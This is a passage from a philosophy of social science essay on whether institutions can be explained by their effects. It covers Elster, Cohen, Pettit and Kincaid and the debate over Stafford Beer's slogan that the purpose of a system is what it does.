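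### Habits, promotions and rival groups

Reinforcement needs only one organisation, which tries different things at different times. *Functional explanation in economics* (Jackson, 2002) describes a case between intended and unrecognised functions. People find a useful institution by accident, notice what it does and then keep it deliberately, like the commander who learned to bomb water mains.

The main weakness of reinforcement is that it favours effects that quickly reach the person who makes the decision. A baker can see within a month that opening on Sundays has raised his takings, but he is much less likely to connect it with an assistant's resignation two years later. So reinforcement could well explain why elders keep a ceremony at which people treat them with respect. It is less likely to explain a ceremony whose benefit is a slow improvement in everyone's loyalty, unless somebody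 is watching for that improvement.

Choosing personnel can change how an organisation behaves even if no individual changes. If a police force promotes officers who make many arrests, in twenty years its commanders will be people who like making arrests. Some of this selection happens without any boss, since officers who dislike the work resign. The selection may not benefit the organisation. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue (2019) studied sales staff at 131 firms and found that the firms tended to promote the best salespeople, even when other information suggested that someone else would manage better. They became managers because they sold well, although that was not what the firms needed from a manager.

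Competition between groups could in principle favour customs that benefit a whole group at some cost to its members. This requires that groups differ in their customs, that the customs outlast individual members, and that they affect which groups grow, break up or attract newcomers. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa cite Max Weber's argument that bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior to other ways of organising, at first for running large armies. States with better-organised armies may have conquered their neighbours. But the neighbours could also deliberately copy them, as Prussia did when it reformed its army after losing to Napoleon in 1806.

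Group selection of this kind is usually slow. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) collected reports of how often local groups in New Guinea broke up or died out. The rates ranged from about 2% to 31% per generation. They calculated that a custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way, which is too slow to explain most of the changes that historians study. Migration also weakens group selection, because newcomers bring their own customs and the groups become more alike.

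### Do institutions persist because they help people cooperate?

Hindriks and Guala (2019) offer a much more general explanation in *The functions of institutions*. They think institutions exist and persist because they produce "cooperative benefits", and that producing these benefits is therefore their function.

Hindriks and Guala draw on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Ann and Bob often meet at a crossroads. Always letting Ann go first is unfair to Bob. If both toss coins, they will sometimes both stop and sometimes crash. A traffic light lets each follow the rule "stop if red, go if green", which is fair and efficient. The rule is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by breaking it alone. Hindriks and Guala regard institutions as rules of this kind. Money, for example, solves the problem of a butcher who wants vegetables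 from a grower who does not want meat.

The benefits need not be equal. Hindriks and Guala suggest that unfair gender norms may still leave couples with more income and more time for their children than they would have with no such norms. They also admit that institutions often arise haphazardly. They say only briefly that cooperative benefits "arguably" play a crucial role in determining which institutions survive.

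In *Against Guala and Hindriks' Functionalist Theory of Institutions* (*Journal of Social Ontology*, 2025), Larue first objects that the theory cannot predict which institution will arise. Drivers could avoid collisions by keeping right, by keeping left, or by keeping right on weekdays and left at weekends. Each of these rules would prevent collisions, so that effect cannot explain why Sweden drives on the right and Britain on the left.

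This objection depends on reading "exist" as "come into existence". Larue has some grounds for that, since Hindriks and Guala keep mentioning existence as well as persistence, but they say in a footnote that they are only accounting for continued existence. The Swedish case does support Larue's complaint that they neglect history, because no general theory of coordination could have explained why Swedes stopped driving on the left in 1967. Parliament changed the rule because neighbouring countries drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, even though voters had rejected the change by a large majority in 1955.

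Larue's next, more serious objection is that by this standard even slavery and very inefficient property laws produce cooperative benefits, because they settle questions that people would otherwise fight over. If every institution has such benefits, the benefits cannot explain why some institutions last and others disappear. Larue concludes that on this theory no institution should ever die out. That goes too far, because an institution can stop solving its problem. For example, shopkeepers stop accepting a currency when prices double every few days, and Hindriks and Guala can easily explain why. But they cannot explain why one working rule outlasts another that works equally well.

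They could reply that they want to explain why countries have any traffic rules at all. Larue finds this question uninteresting. It seems reasonable to ask, though we learn little about any particular institution from a theory that answers it.

Another problem is that an equilibrium can persist without benefiting anyone. When the people in the front row at a concert stand up, everyone behind them has to stand to see. Everyone would be more comfortable if they all sat, but they keep standing because anyone who sat down alone would be worse off. Some institutions that do have cooperative benefits may persist for the same reason. Drivers keep to the right because they would otherwise crash into people who keep to the right, and they would still keep to the right even if keeping left were much better for everybody.

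Larue grants that incentives like these could provide the missing feedback from an institution's effects to its survival. Whether they do in a given case is an empirical question, because people also keep promises that no longer benefit them and obey speed limits on empty roads. Larue doubts that either incentives or a sense of duty will explain every institution. That is probably right, so anyone who wants to explain an institution's survival by its benefits has to study that institution.

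### When selection is strong enough

A real advantage may still be too small to matter. Suppose that 10% of bakeries open on Sundays, and that their number grows 1% faster each year than the number of other bakeries. It would take about 220 years for half of all bakeries to open on Sundays. If their number grew 20% faster, it would take about 12 years. Few trades stay the same for 220 years, so a 1% advantage is unlikely to explain why a custom is common today, unless imitation or reinforcement also helped to spread it.

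The practice must also last long enough for its advantage to have an effect. If 2% of the bakeries that open on Sundays stop doing so each year for unrelated reasons, and no others start, an advantage of 1% will not keep the practice from dying out. As with genetic drift in animals, luck matters most when numbers are small. In a town with four bakeries, one fire can affect which practices survive more than opening hours do.

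Shops, restaurants and small firms often meet these conditions, because there are many of them, they try different things and they frequently close. National constitutions rarely meet them, because there are fewer than two hundred countries, they copy one another, and their governments often change the rules before any difference in results becomes clear. An explanation of a constitution by its effects therefore usually has to rely on what people noticed and wanted, or on a benefit large enough to show up quickly.

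Even strong selection supports a claim about function only for the effect that caused something to be selected. If churchgoers meet outside a bakery on Sundays but buy nothing, their meetings don't help it stay in business, so they are a by-product of the bakery rather than its function, however much the churchgoers enjoy them.

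## Does a social function need a known mechanism?

Sociologists often find that a practice meets some need of a group and conclude that it exists because it meets that need. They seldom show that bankruptcy, imitation, reinforcement or any similar process connects the two. Critics of such explanations argue roughly as follows:

1. A need does not produce the practice that meets it, because another practice could have met it instead.
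2. An effect therefore explains a practice only if it helps to keep the practice going.
3. Nobody can know that it does so without knowing the mechanism.
4. For most of the functions that sociologists have proposed, nobody has shown a mechanism.

If all four premises are true, most functional explanations in sociology have no support. Carl Hempel made the point about needs in 1959, and from the late 1970s Jon Elster argued that functional explanations must specify a mechanism.

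### Needs and substitutes

Hempel required an explanation to allow one to infer the thing explained. Cummins discusses the inference that a functional explanation of the heart seems to offer:

(a) This animal's body is working properly.

(b) Such a body works properly only if its blood circulates.

(c) A heart would make its blood circulate.

(d) Therefore the animal has a heart.

The conclusion does not follow. A phone works only if its battery has some charge, and plugging it into the wall would charge it, but the owner of a working phone may have charged it from a laptop. The argument would work if only a heart could make blood circulate, but surgeons use artificial pumps. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that the animal has something that circulates its blood, which doesn't explain why the animal has a heart.

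The weaker conclusion is still useful in some social cases. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe models that ignore the history of any particular practice and show why people in a certain situation would tend to develop some practice of that kind. One of their examples is Elinor Ostrom's work on the rules people use to protect shared resources. She described fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who drew lots for the best spots. Such a model could explain why a fishing town has some rule about who fishes where, but not why it draws lots instead of auctioning the spots. It must also include how people get from the problem to a rule, because some towns keep quarrelling.

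Hempel's argument refutes the inference from a need to a particular practice. But if the fishers of Alanya kept the lottery because they noticed that it reduced fights, their experience explains why it has lasted. An auction might have worked just as well, but that doesn't cast doubt on this explanation, just as a commuter's being able to walk doesn't cast doubt on the claim that she came by bus.

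### Elster's five conditions

Elster accepted that an effect can explain a practice in principle. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) he set out what this would require. According to Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, he held that a function F explains a practice X in a group Z if and only if:

1. X produces F.
2. F benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend F.
4. The people in Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
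5. F maintains X through a feedback loop that passes through Z.

Elster's requirement to name the group that benefits was an improvement on talk about the needs of society. A planning rule can benefit homeowners and harm tenants, so an author who follows Elster has to say whose benefit keeps the rule in force. Elster's main complaint was that authors show that somebody benefits from a practice and then assume that the benefit feeds back to sustain it.

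Elster also objected to the way some Marxists handled awkward evidence. They say that the state serves the capitalists when it cuts taxes on profits, and that it serves the capitalists' long-term interests when it limits the working day despite factory owners' protests. In a passage of *Ulysses and the Sirens* that Stafforini quotes, Elster replied that functional analysis "cannot invoke indirect strategies". If a state survives because of its effects on capitalists, the immediate harm should change or destroy it before the later benefits arrive. He argued that only somebody with a plan can accept a loss now for a gain later, and that there was no evidence of such a plan.

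Elster was right about the shifting time scale, but his argument about delay is too strong. Delay makes the loop harder to establish, but not impossible. An oak grows for decades before it produces acorns, and natural selection can favour this delay because many oaks live long enough to reproduce. A state can likewise survive years of complaints from factory owners, who cannot replace it whenever they dislike a law.

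### Does inequality fill important posts?

The sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore made one of the best-known functional claims in *Some Principles of Stratification* (1945). They argued that every society has to fill its posts and get people to do the work. Some posts matter more than others, and some require rare talent or long training. Hardly anyone would go through the expense and strain of medical training, for example, without the prospect of a large reward. A post that is easy to fill can carry a low reward even if it is important. Davis and Moore concluded that inequality is an "unconsciously evolved device" for getting the most qualified people into the most important posts.

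The claim does badly on Elster's conditions:

| Condition | Does inequality meet it? |
|---|---|
| It produces the effect | Partly. High pay attracts applicants, but poverty keeps some able children from training. |
| The effect benefits the group | Patients benefit from having surgeons, but the poorest may lose more than they gain. |
| Those who produce it do not intend the effect | Often not. Hospitals raise surgeons' pay in order to recruit surgeons. |
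| The group does not recognise the effect | No. People commonly defend high salaries on exactly these grounds. |
| The effect maintains it | Davis and Moore described no feedback loop for whole societies. |

The missing loop is the most serious failure. One possible loop is that societies with too little inequality leave vital posts empty and then collapse, but nobody has a record of enough societies to show this. A better candidate is the labour market, where hospitals compete for surgeons when they are scarce and their pay rises. This can explain why surgeons earn more than porters, but not why somebody inherits a fortune and never works. It can't even explain all of the surgeons' pay, because a profession may keep its earnings high by limiting training places, in which case part of the inequality persists because posts are left unfilled.

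Other arrangements might also serve the same function (functional equivalents). In 1953 the sociologist Melvin Tumin replied to Davis and Moore that a sense of duty or the satisfaction of the work might draw people to difficult posts. A government could also pay for medical training, so that doctors would not need high salaries to recover its cost. Even if a society must fill its important posts, it may not need as much inequality as it has.

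### Must nobody notice the benefit?

Hospital managers know why they pay surgeons more. Under Elster's conditions, that knowledge alone rules out a functional explanation of the higher pay, even though pay is the part of Davis and Moore's claim with the clearest mechanism.

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think the conditions about intention and recognition disqualify nearly everything, because a recurrent effect extremely rarely escapes everybody's notice. They also point to claims that sociologists still make about powerful groups. Charles Tilly, for example, called his own account of inequality "weakly functional" because he expected powerful people to be better than others at creating arrangements that protect their position. Many of those people presumably know what they are doing. If landlords on a town council vote to keep a rule that raises rents, Elster's scheme excludes the case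 because the landlords understand the rule's effect.

Elster could reply that the landlords' intentions already explain the rule, without any mention of functions. That is fair if every landlord votes with the rents in mind, but often only some do. The council may have passed the rule to keep factories away from houses, a few landlords may have noticed years later that rents had risen, and the others may have gone along out of habit. The higher rents then helped keep the rule in force, partly because some people noticed them. An investigator should say who noticed what and when, but can still accept the functional explanation if somebody noticed the effect.

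Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa still require a process of selection or reinforcement, so they keep the substance of Elster's fifth condition but drop the third and fourth.

### Cohen's consequence laws

The philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected the demand for a known mechanism. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he argued that a functional explanation can rest on a "consequence law", which in its simplest form is that whenever X would produce F, X comes about.

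For instance, suppose that factories grow in the industries where size would cut costs, and stay small in the rest. Then there is good reason to think that they grow because growth cuts costs. The owners may have worked this out, or the small factories may have gone bankrupt, but a researcher can support the explanation before finding out which. According to AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, Cohen thought researchers could establish such a law by proposing it, checking it against cases and looking for counterexamples.

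Cohen also had his own solution to the puzzle about time. The stronger ties that follow a Hopi ceremony cannot have caused it. But it may already be true beforehand that a ceremony *would* strengthen people's ties, and Cohen held that this earlier fact explains the performance. His account has an advantage over one that relies on past performances, because it could apply even to the first ceremony. But it makes the need for some connecting process more obvious since, as Durkheim argued about needs, a ceremony does not come about just because it would help people.

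Cohen's best evidence came from the history of biology. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in 1980, he pointed out that people had explained the features of animals by their usefulness long before Darwin found the mechanism. Even before Darwin knew how this could happen, he believed that useful features exist because they are useful. In Cohen's view, the discovery of natural selection vindicated those earlier explanations. Marx too could have been right that an institution exists because of its effects, even if he couldn't say how.

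The philosopher Peter Singer, whose review had prompted the letter, replied that Darwin's theory does not need the idea of a feature's "value to the species", only the effects that different neck lengths had on the survival and reproduction of earlier giraffes. Those are still effects of the necks, so Singer did not show that Darwin had abolished explanation by effects. But he did show that Cohen had named the wrong beneficiary, since a long neck can spread by helping the giraffes that have it, whether or not it helps the species.

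Before Darwin, people also disagreed about the mechanism. William Paley argued in 1802 that useful organs showed the work of God. If he had been right, animals would still have had eyes because eyes are useful, since God would have made them for that reason. So evidence that usefulness matters can be strong while the mechanism remains unknown. But naturalists could compare thousands of species, each with features that suited its way of life, and few social scientists have evidence that good.

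### Economic relations and productive growth

Cohen wanted consequence laws in order to defend Marx's theory of history. Marx distinguished a society's productive forces, such as its tools, skills and raw materials, from its relations of production, which determine who controls them. On Cohen's reading, the productive forces tend to grow, and a society has the economic relations it has because they suit that growth. When those relations begin to hold back growth, or "fetter" it in Marx's word, they eventually give way to others. On this view, capitalism replaced feudalism because it allowed production to grow faster.

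Testing this law requires a way to tell when a set of relations would promote growth. Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, shows how difficult that is. G. A. Cohen suggested that relations fetter production when it does less well than it would under different relations, even if it is still growing, and that the best measure might be the standard of living rather than total output. But suppose that new relations would bring people more pay for longer hours, or would raise average income while making the poorest worse off. Unless the theory specifies whether these are improvements, we can't tell whether it predicts the change.

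The theory also leaves much unexplained. Its most cautious version explains economic relations only where they affect growth. Joshua Cohen points out that this version cannot explain, for example, an emancipation of slaves that made no difference to production. He thinks such gaps matter a great deal in a theory meant to help us understand exploitation and how it might end.

Serfdom is an awkward case for the law. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, serfdom mostly disappeared in the west but later became harsher in much of the east. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the balance of power between lords and peasants explained the difference. If free labour would have raised production in the east, the law implies that it should have arrived there, but it took centuries to do so. A defender can reply that it did eventually arrive, but allowing several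 hundred years for the effect makes the law very hard to refute.

Knowing the mechanism would help predict where and when change will happen. Prussia began to abolish serfdom in 1807, the year after its defeat by Napoleon, when reformers hoped that free peasants would make the state richer and stronger. If military competition forces rulers to adopt more productive relations, those relations should change soonest where a ruler has strong neighbours. The general law does not specify where or when to expect change. G. A. Cohen discussed possible mechanisms in his book and admitted that Marx had left a gap there.

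### The problem of a common cause

Elster answered that a consequence law could hold without explaining anything, because a third factor might produce both sides of it. Imagine that every town where a weekly market would increase trade has one, and that no other town does. Suppose also that only towns with a railway station have markets. The railway brings visitors, so a market there would increase trade. The railway company also rents its goods yard to stallholders on the one day a week it is empty, and would do so even if the nearby shops gained nothing. The law holds in every town, but the increase in trade is a by-product of the markets and not the reason they exist.

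A sound law can also fail to explain a particular case. A town's council may have been about to open a market to increase trade when the railway company opened one for the rent. The town would have had a market anyway, but the benefit to trade did not cause the railway company to open this one.

Cohen agreed that some mechanism must exist, but he replied in 1982 that a suitable range of cases can support a functional explanation even if nobody can suggest what the mechanism is. A researcher who suspects that the railway is a common cause can look for towns where the station has no spare yard, or where a busy road brings the visitors instead. Epidemiologists deal with common causes in much the same way.

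This reply is right in principle, but it makes the test sound easier than it is. Daniel Steel explains the difficulty in *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science*. A functional explanation involves a second-order causal claim, in which the cause is itself a causal relation. A researcher can find out whether markets increase trade by comparing towns with and without them. But to find out whether markets exist *because* they increase trade, she has to compare towns where a market would increase trade with towns where it would not. The two groups are likely to differ in many other ways. Towns in the second group may be smaller, poorer or further from a main road, and any of these could explain why they have no market.

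Evidence about the mechanism can get around this problem. For example, the minutes of a council meeting may show that members looked at the shops' takings before renewing the market's licence. Steel adds that the mechanism need not consist of interactions between individuals. Towns with markets could grow while other towns shrink. So one can accept Elster's demand for mechanisms without accepting his methodological individualism, the view that explanations in social science should ultimately be about individuals.

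In *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, Schwartz (1993) argues that Elster's mechanism-based view of explanation provides a better defence of functional explanation than Cohen's law-based view. Neither side would have welcomed this conclusion, but the market example supports it. The council's minutes would show that the benefit to trade kept this market open, which the law could not establish even if it had no exceptions.

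Elster worried about accepting bad explanations that sound convincing, while Cohen worried more about rejecting true ones because they were incomplete. In comments on a seminar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright wrote that part of the dispute was over how to tell a robust functional explanation from a "phony" one, and that Elster saw the feedback mechanism as the only safeguard. Elster's worry seems more pressing in sociology, because people can easily think of a benefit for almost any institution.

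### Pettit on resilience without past selection

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, concedes that for most social functions there is no evidence that selection ever took place. He proposes that these functions can still explain why a practice is resilient. For example, stronger ties would explain the resilience of the Hopi ceremony if families revived it after a drought. He calls the process that would save a practice in this way "virtual selection".

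He compares this sort of control to posts on either side of a rolling ball. The ball rolls straight and never touches the posts, so they do not explain its movement. But they would knock it back if a gust of wind pushed it aside, so they explain why it can be relied on to stay on course.

His main social example is the golf club. He asks us to imagine that golf clubs spread only because people enjoy playing golf. The clubs also let well-off members make useful business contacts, though at first this does nothing to keep the clubs going. Then the fees rise sharply. Members ask whether the game is worth the money, notice how much business they do on the course, and stay. Anyone who leaves soon notices the loss of contacts. The contacts explain why the clubs can survive such a shock, even if one has never happened.

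Pettit also appeals to the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about equal numbers of males and females. Suppose a population of 20 males and 80 females produces 160 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average eight offspring and the females two. Parents who have mostly sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and an inherited tendency to produce sons will spread. This advantage shrinks as males become more common and disappears when the numbers are equal. The reverse happens if there are too few females. This explains why the ratio is stable without explaining how it first became equal.

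Fisher's case differs from the golf clubs in that selection has probably corrected the sex ratio many times. It also shows that Pettit has not done away with mechanisms, since Fisher described exactly what would restore the balance. An explanation of resilience needs evidence of a mechanism that is ready to act, even if it has not acted yet.

Pettit does this most fully for harsh criminal penalties. He suggests that the media publicise any outrageous crime, the public responds with outrage, and politicians who want to be re-elected have to show that they share it. The only effective way to do so in a headline or a short television clip is to call for harsher penalties. If a government adopts milder penalties, a terrible crime will sooner or later occur, and the same pressure will bring the old ones back. Harsh penalties would then be resilient because they placate the public, whether or not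 they reduce crime.

Each step can be checked, and one step does not always lead to the next. Britain stopped hanging murderers in 1965 and has never resumed, despite many terrible murders and decades of polls in which most people wanted hanging restored. Members of Parliament could evidently refuse and still win elections. Pettit's account may be true of some penalties in some countries, but the mechanism has to be strong enough to overcome whatever works against it.

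He links his proposal to Cohen's by arguing that there is no mystery about how a consequence law could be true if it means only that useful institutions are resilient. This defends a weaker claim than Cohen wanted. As Cohen reads him, Marx explains why capitalism replaced feudalism, but resilience can explain only why an arrangement would be hard to remove once people had it.

### Where virtual selection runs out

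Pettit is less confident about Davis and Moore's claim. Suppose a country abolished most of its inequality and important posts began to go unfilled. Everyone might notice the loss, but no individual could bring the old system back, whereas a golfer who misses his contacts can rejoin the club. Pettit concludes that this loss would make inequality resilient only if some central agency, such as a government, would respond by restoring inequality, and he leaves open whether one would.

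Governments have sometimes tried to widen gaps in pay. In 1931 Stalin blamed the constant turnover of workers in Soviet factories partly on pay that was too equal, and called for a bigger difference between skilled and unskilled wages. Employers who are free to set wages can also widen the gaps without any central agency, by bidding for scarce workers. So differences in pay may well be resilient for something like Davis and Moore's reason. The same argument doesn't support inherited privilege, because a factory can attract engineers without its owner's children inheriting wealth.

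Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, questions whether effects are really held in reserve as Pettit describes. He criticises Pettit's parallel theory of self-interest, on which people normally follow social rules without thinking of their own advantage, and start to calculate only when a rule works against their interests. Golf clubs are an example there too, but Hindriks observes that people often compare clubs' fees before they join, so self-interest was probably at work from the start. The same objection applies to Pettit's suggestion that slave-owners might have kept slaves out of habit, and thought about the cost of freeing them only when critics challenged slavery, because slave-owners bought slaves in a market as cheap labour.

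Hindriks also objects that motives usually work together. Someone who decides not to cheat may feel guilty at the thought and also fear what others would say, and neither motive has to be sufficient on its own. People do not have to be aware of their self-interest for it to move them. If self-interest always brought people back into line, it would be hard to explain why they ever break rules. Self-interest can disrupt a practice, as when golfers resign because membership costs too much. Pettit allows this, but Hindriks finds no account of when self-interest will disrupt a practice and when it will protect one.

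These objections do not rule out virtual selection. But Pettit himself says the golf clubs' effects have probably mattered at some point, and he suggests that an effect which would protect a practice has often protected it before. Pure cases, in which an effect explains a practice's resilience but has never helped it persist, therefore look rare. In ordinary cases, Hindriks's criticism brings the explanation back to reinforcement, for which there should be some historical evidence.

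### Kincaid's middle position

Harold Kincaid treats a functional claim as two causal claims, that a practice has a certain effect and that the practice persists because of that effect. On his view, both need evidence, but not a special kind. The complaint, noted on AcaWiki, that functionalists offer little statistical support is a reason to collect that support rather than to reject every functional explanation in advance.

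Researchers often establish causes without knowing mechanisms. In 1847 the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis made staff in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime. The death rate among mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June, although nobody yet had a good theory of germs. Knowing a mechanism is also not enough to establish the size of its effect. Hospitals bid for surgeons, for example, but that alone does not show how much of a country's inequality the bidding explains.

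Kincaid therefore argues that the need for a mechanism depends on the case. A researcher who has many comparable cases and a good way to rule out common causes may not need one. But if the researcher has only a single country to study, or a handful of cases that differ in many ways, evidence of the mechanism may be the only way to tell a function from a by-product.

None of these replies refutes the premise that needs do not produce what would meet them. The premise that an effect must help to keep a practice going also holds when the question is why the practice has persisted. If the question is what would happen under threat, Pettit is right that the effect need not have done anything yet. The premise that nobody can know whether an effect helps to sustain a practice without knowing the mechanism is false as a general rule, but Steel's problem makes looking for a mechanism good advice in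 much of social science. The last premise, that nobody has shown a mechanism for most proposed functions, can only be judged one function at a time. Davis and Moore's claim about inequality as a whole still has neither a demonstrated mechanism nor a range of comparable societies to support it.

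## Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Outside academic social science, people who say that an institution has a hidden function seldom look for a mechanism, and many instead quote Stafford Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer was a British management consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, to companies and governments. He used the slogan in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), apparently for the first time, and again in *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985). In the later book, according to a commenter at sablegm, Beer then adds that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it "consistently fails to do". Quality Digest attributes that sentence to the 1979 book, and some other versions have "constantly" in place of "consistently".

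People often quote a passage from Beer's October 2001 address at the University of Valladolid, published in a journal as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). As quoted in Squishy Computer's *POSIWID*, he called the slogan "a basic dictum" that stands for "bald fact". He thought that this was a better starting point for understanding than assumptions about good intentions, prejudices about what to expect, moral judgement or ignorance of the circumstances.

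### Advice to observers

Managers tend to describe a procedure to a consultant by what it is meant to achieve. Beer advised watching what the organisation does and inferring the purpose from that. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between its repair shops. The parts came so slowly that other things went wrong with his car while he waited. He guessed that the system served the company by keeping down the money tied up in stock, though from his own point of view it was a system for not supplying spare parts.

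He also complained that the nearest mainline station was forty miles from his home in Wales, and concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He admitted that such examples might be absurd, but thought they supported his view that purpose is something an observer attributes to a system. On that view, the car company and its customer can both be right, but neither has explained why the company handles parts as it does. Each has picked an effect that matters to them, which is how people identify role functions.

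The systems scientist Donella Meadows gave a related rule in *Thinking in Systems*, published posthumously in 2008: "Purposes are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals." She advised watching a system for a while to see how it behaves. This is a sensible reason not to rely on mission statements, but it doesn't reduce purpose to results. A hospital that buys a better scanner and sends patients for a second round of treatment behaves as if its purpose is to cure them, even if many of them die.

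Other writers have turned the slogan into a much stronger claim. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are "precisely what it was designed to do". This is an assumption about intentions, which Beer had said observers should consider only after starting from the facts.

### Alexander's objections

In April 2025 Scott Alexander attacked the slogan on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that if the slogan were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients. The purpose of the Ukrainian army would be to get stuck in a years-long stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. He used these cases to make more than one argument, and the arguments are not equally strong.

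The army example shows that people often try to do something and fail. Ukraine's and Russia's armies are both trying to win. Alexander adds that if one side had lost, the slogan would imply that losing had been its army's purpose. This refutes the slogan as a general rule, but it does not show that any particular failing organisation is trying to succeed.

The buses show that systems have side effects. Meadows quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who objected to the term "side effects" and took it to mean roughly "effects which I hadn't foreseen or don't want to think about". Hardin was right that exhaust warms the planet whatever anyone calls it. But the city does not run buses because of the exhaust, and in that sense the exhaust is a by-product. In the follow-up post *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander imagined a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide,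 and whose pipes people sometimes ride motorcycles along. Like the bus system, this department emits gas and helps people get around. But the bus company might buy a clean engine if somebody invented one, while the department would have no use for it.

One of Beer's defenders at sablegm replied that a competent analyst would count everything the buses do, including carrying passengers. This rules out the silliest answers. But the buses also crush ants, and a complete list of their effects doesn't show which effect is the purpose.

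Alexander's best argument is that knowing what a system is trying to do helps predict its behaviour, even when it fails. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme, but someone who knows that it is trying to keep them out can still predict that it will question security staff and intercept messages. Likewise, a hospital that usually cures two-thirds of its patients will not try to lower its cure rate when it is about to reach 70%, as it would if two-thirds were its goal.

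This argument agrees with Meadows's rule, because questioning staff and buying scanners are things these organisations do. But Alexander disagrees with her over whether to consider what people say. When the Biden administration stopped the chip maker NVIDIA from selling advanced chips to China, an observer who ignored all statements could not have told whether the administration wanted to slow Chinese AI, punish China for something else or save the Chinese from bad chips. Stated aims, lobbying records and some knowledge of foreign policy rule out most of these possibilities. A stated purpose can be a lie, but it is still evidence, and it is stronger evidence when the behaviour fits it.

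### When nobody fixes the failure

Many of Alexander's readers defended the weaker claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, people should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. One reader retold a joke about a man who gets another cat from the animal shelter each time coyotes eat one of his outdoor cats. His neighbour remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

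Alexander agreed that a hidden purpose is worth considering, but objected that the slogan allows no other possibility. For example, the man with the cats could keep the next one indoors, so his behaviour shows that he tolerates the deaths or doesn't learn, but not that he wants to feed coyotes. Sometimes nobody can fix the failure. When a commenter suggested that a hospital which cured 99% of its patients would need a different design, Alexander replied that this would take more money, which hospitals have certainly already thought of.

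Reddy gives a better defence in *Come On Scott Alexander*. He accepts that hospitals fail because curing cancer is hard, but argues that a civil service that rewards caution will be slow even if its leaders want rapid change, and that different incentives would make it faster. Reddy thinks it is reasonable to treat an organisation's results as its purpose when changing its structure could change those results. Alexander objected that "purpose" is just another word for "goal". Reddy answered that individuals have goals, while systems have purposes, and that an organisation's founders, leaders and staff often want different things.

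Reddy is right to separate problems that are hard to solve from problems that an organisation makes for itself. But many results that people could change are nobody's purpose, and nothing rewards them. Beer himself described one in a lecture for his seventieth birthday, *The Culpabliss Error* (1996). He took a small pill every day for diabetes, which often makes people's fingers clumsy. The pills used to come in a bottle. When hygiene experts had each one sealed in a foil-backed blister pack instead, he began to drop them on the floor. A different package would have solved the problem, but dropping pills did not keep the blister packs in use.

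The explanation still lacks a link from the result back to the arrangement. Beer described such a link in a seminar, *Syntegration*. In his model of an organisation, some parts do the work it exists to do, and others, such as the computer department, support them. A supporting part sometimes starts to preserve itself for its own sake. Beer called this "pathological autopoiesis", from a biologist's term for the way living things produce themselves. His example was a specialised committee that should have closed when its job was done, but stays for ever and begins to pay its members. If the members keep it open because it pays them, the pay explains why it still exists. They may know this, so the explanation can be partly intentional.

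Some people go further and say that any organisation set up to solve a problem will work to prolong it. Alexander asks whether there would be fewer fires without the fire department. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the department makes fires worse overall, but firefighters can put out fires and still resist closing a station the city no longer needs.

### Outcomes that come back

Another defence concerns results that return after people try to remove them. One commenter argued that it makes sense to speak of a system's purpose when the system adapts to interference and continues towards the same result, even if nobody intended that result. Another took the slogan to mean that a system produces a result as reliably as if somebody had designed it to, so a small fix will not help.

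A result that keeps coming back is some evidence of goal-direction or resilience, but it has simpler explanations too. A puddle under a leaking roof comes back after every mopping because mopping doesn't fix the leak. A result may also have several causes. Alexander lists six reasons for high house prices in the United States, including neighbours who want quiet suburbs, environmentalists who protect empty land, and homeowners who want their property to keep its value. A reform that deals with only one of these may have little effect, even if nothing counteracts it.

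The housing case also raises the question of which system people mean. A city may have an office that makes homes slightly more affordable while other policies make them much less so. Alexander describes homelessness in San Francisco similarly. Some groups build shelters, and others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each does roughly what it says it does. Somebody who calls all these groups one system and asks why it prolongs homelessness is treating them as a single organisation, though nobody runs them as one. Their conflict may well prolong homelessness, but that does not make prolonging it a purpose.

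### Would they drop the bad effect if they could?

The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested a test based on the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which is whether the people involved in a system would gladly keep its good effect without the bad one if they could. She thought this was true of a cancer hospital but not of the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that makes federal agencies review the environmental effects of their projects. Some of the people who use the law presumably want the delays that these reviews cause.

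Alexander called this an interesting test, but asked what it would mean for a charity to switch. Suppose the charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive. The board, the donors and the junior staff might favour the switch, and the chief executive might oppose it. If the charity's actions are compromises between these people, the test has no single answer.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know the purpose of the charity as a whole, but a less serious one for someone trying to explain the salary. If the chief executive can block any cut, her wish to be paid helps explain why the salary continues, whatever the donors prefer. So we should put the question to the people who can change the arrangement.

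The test has another weakness, which Alexander does not mention. The terror bomber might gladly switch to a method that broke the enemy's will without killing anyone, so he would pass the test. Yet Sargeant's own summary of the doctrine rules out bad effects intended as a means.

Even a perfect test of motive would miss selected functions. The imaginary parks department never thought about people sleeping on benches, so asking what its staff wanted would not explain the armrests.

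### What the slogan could mean

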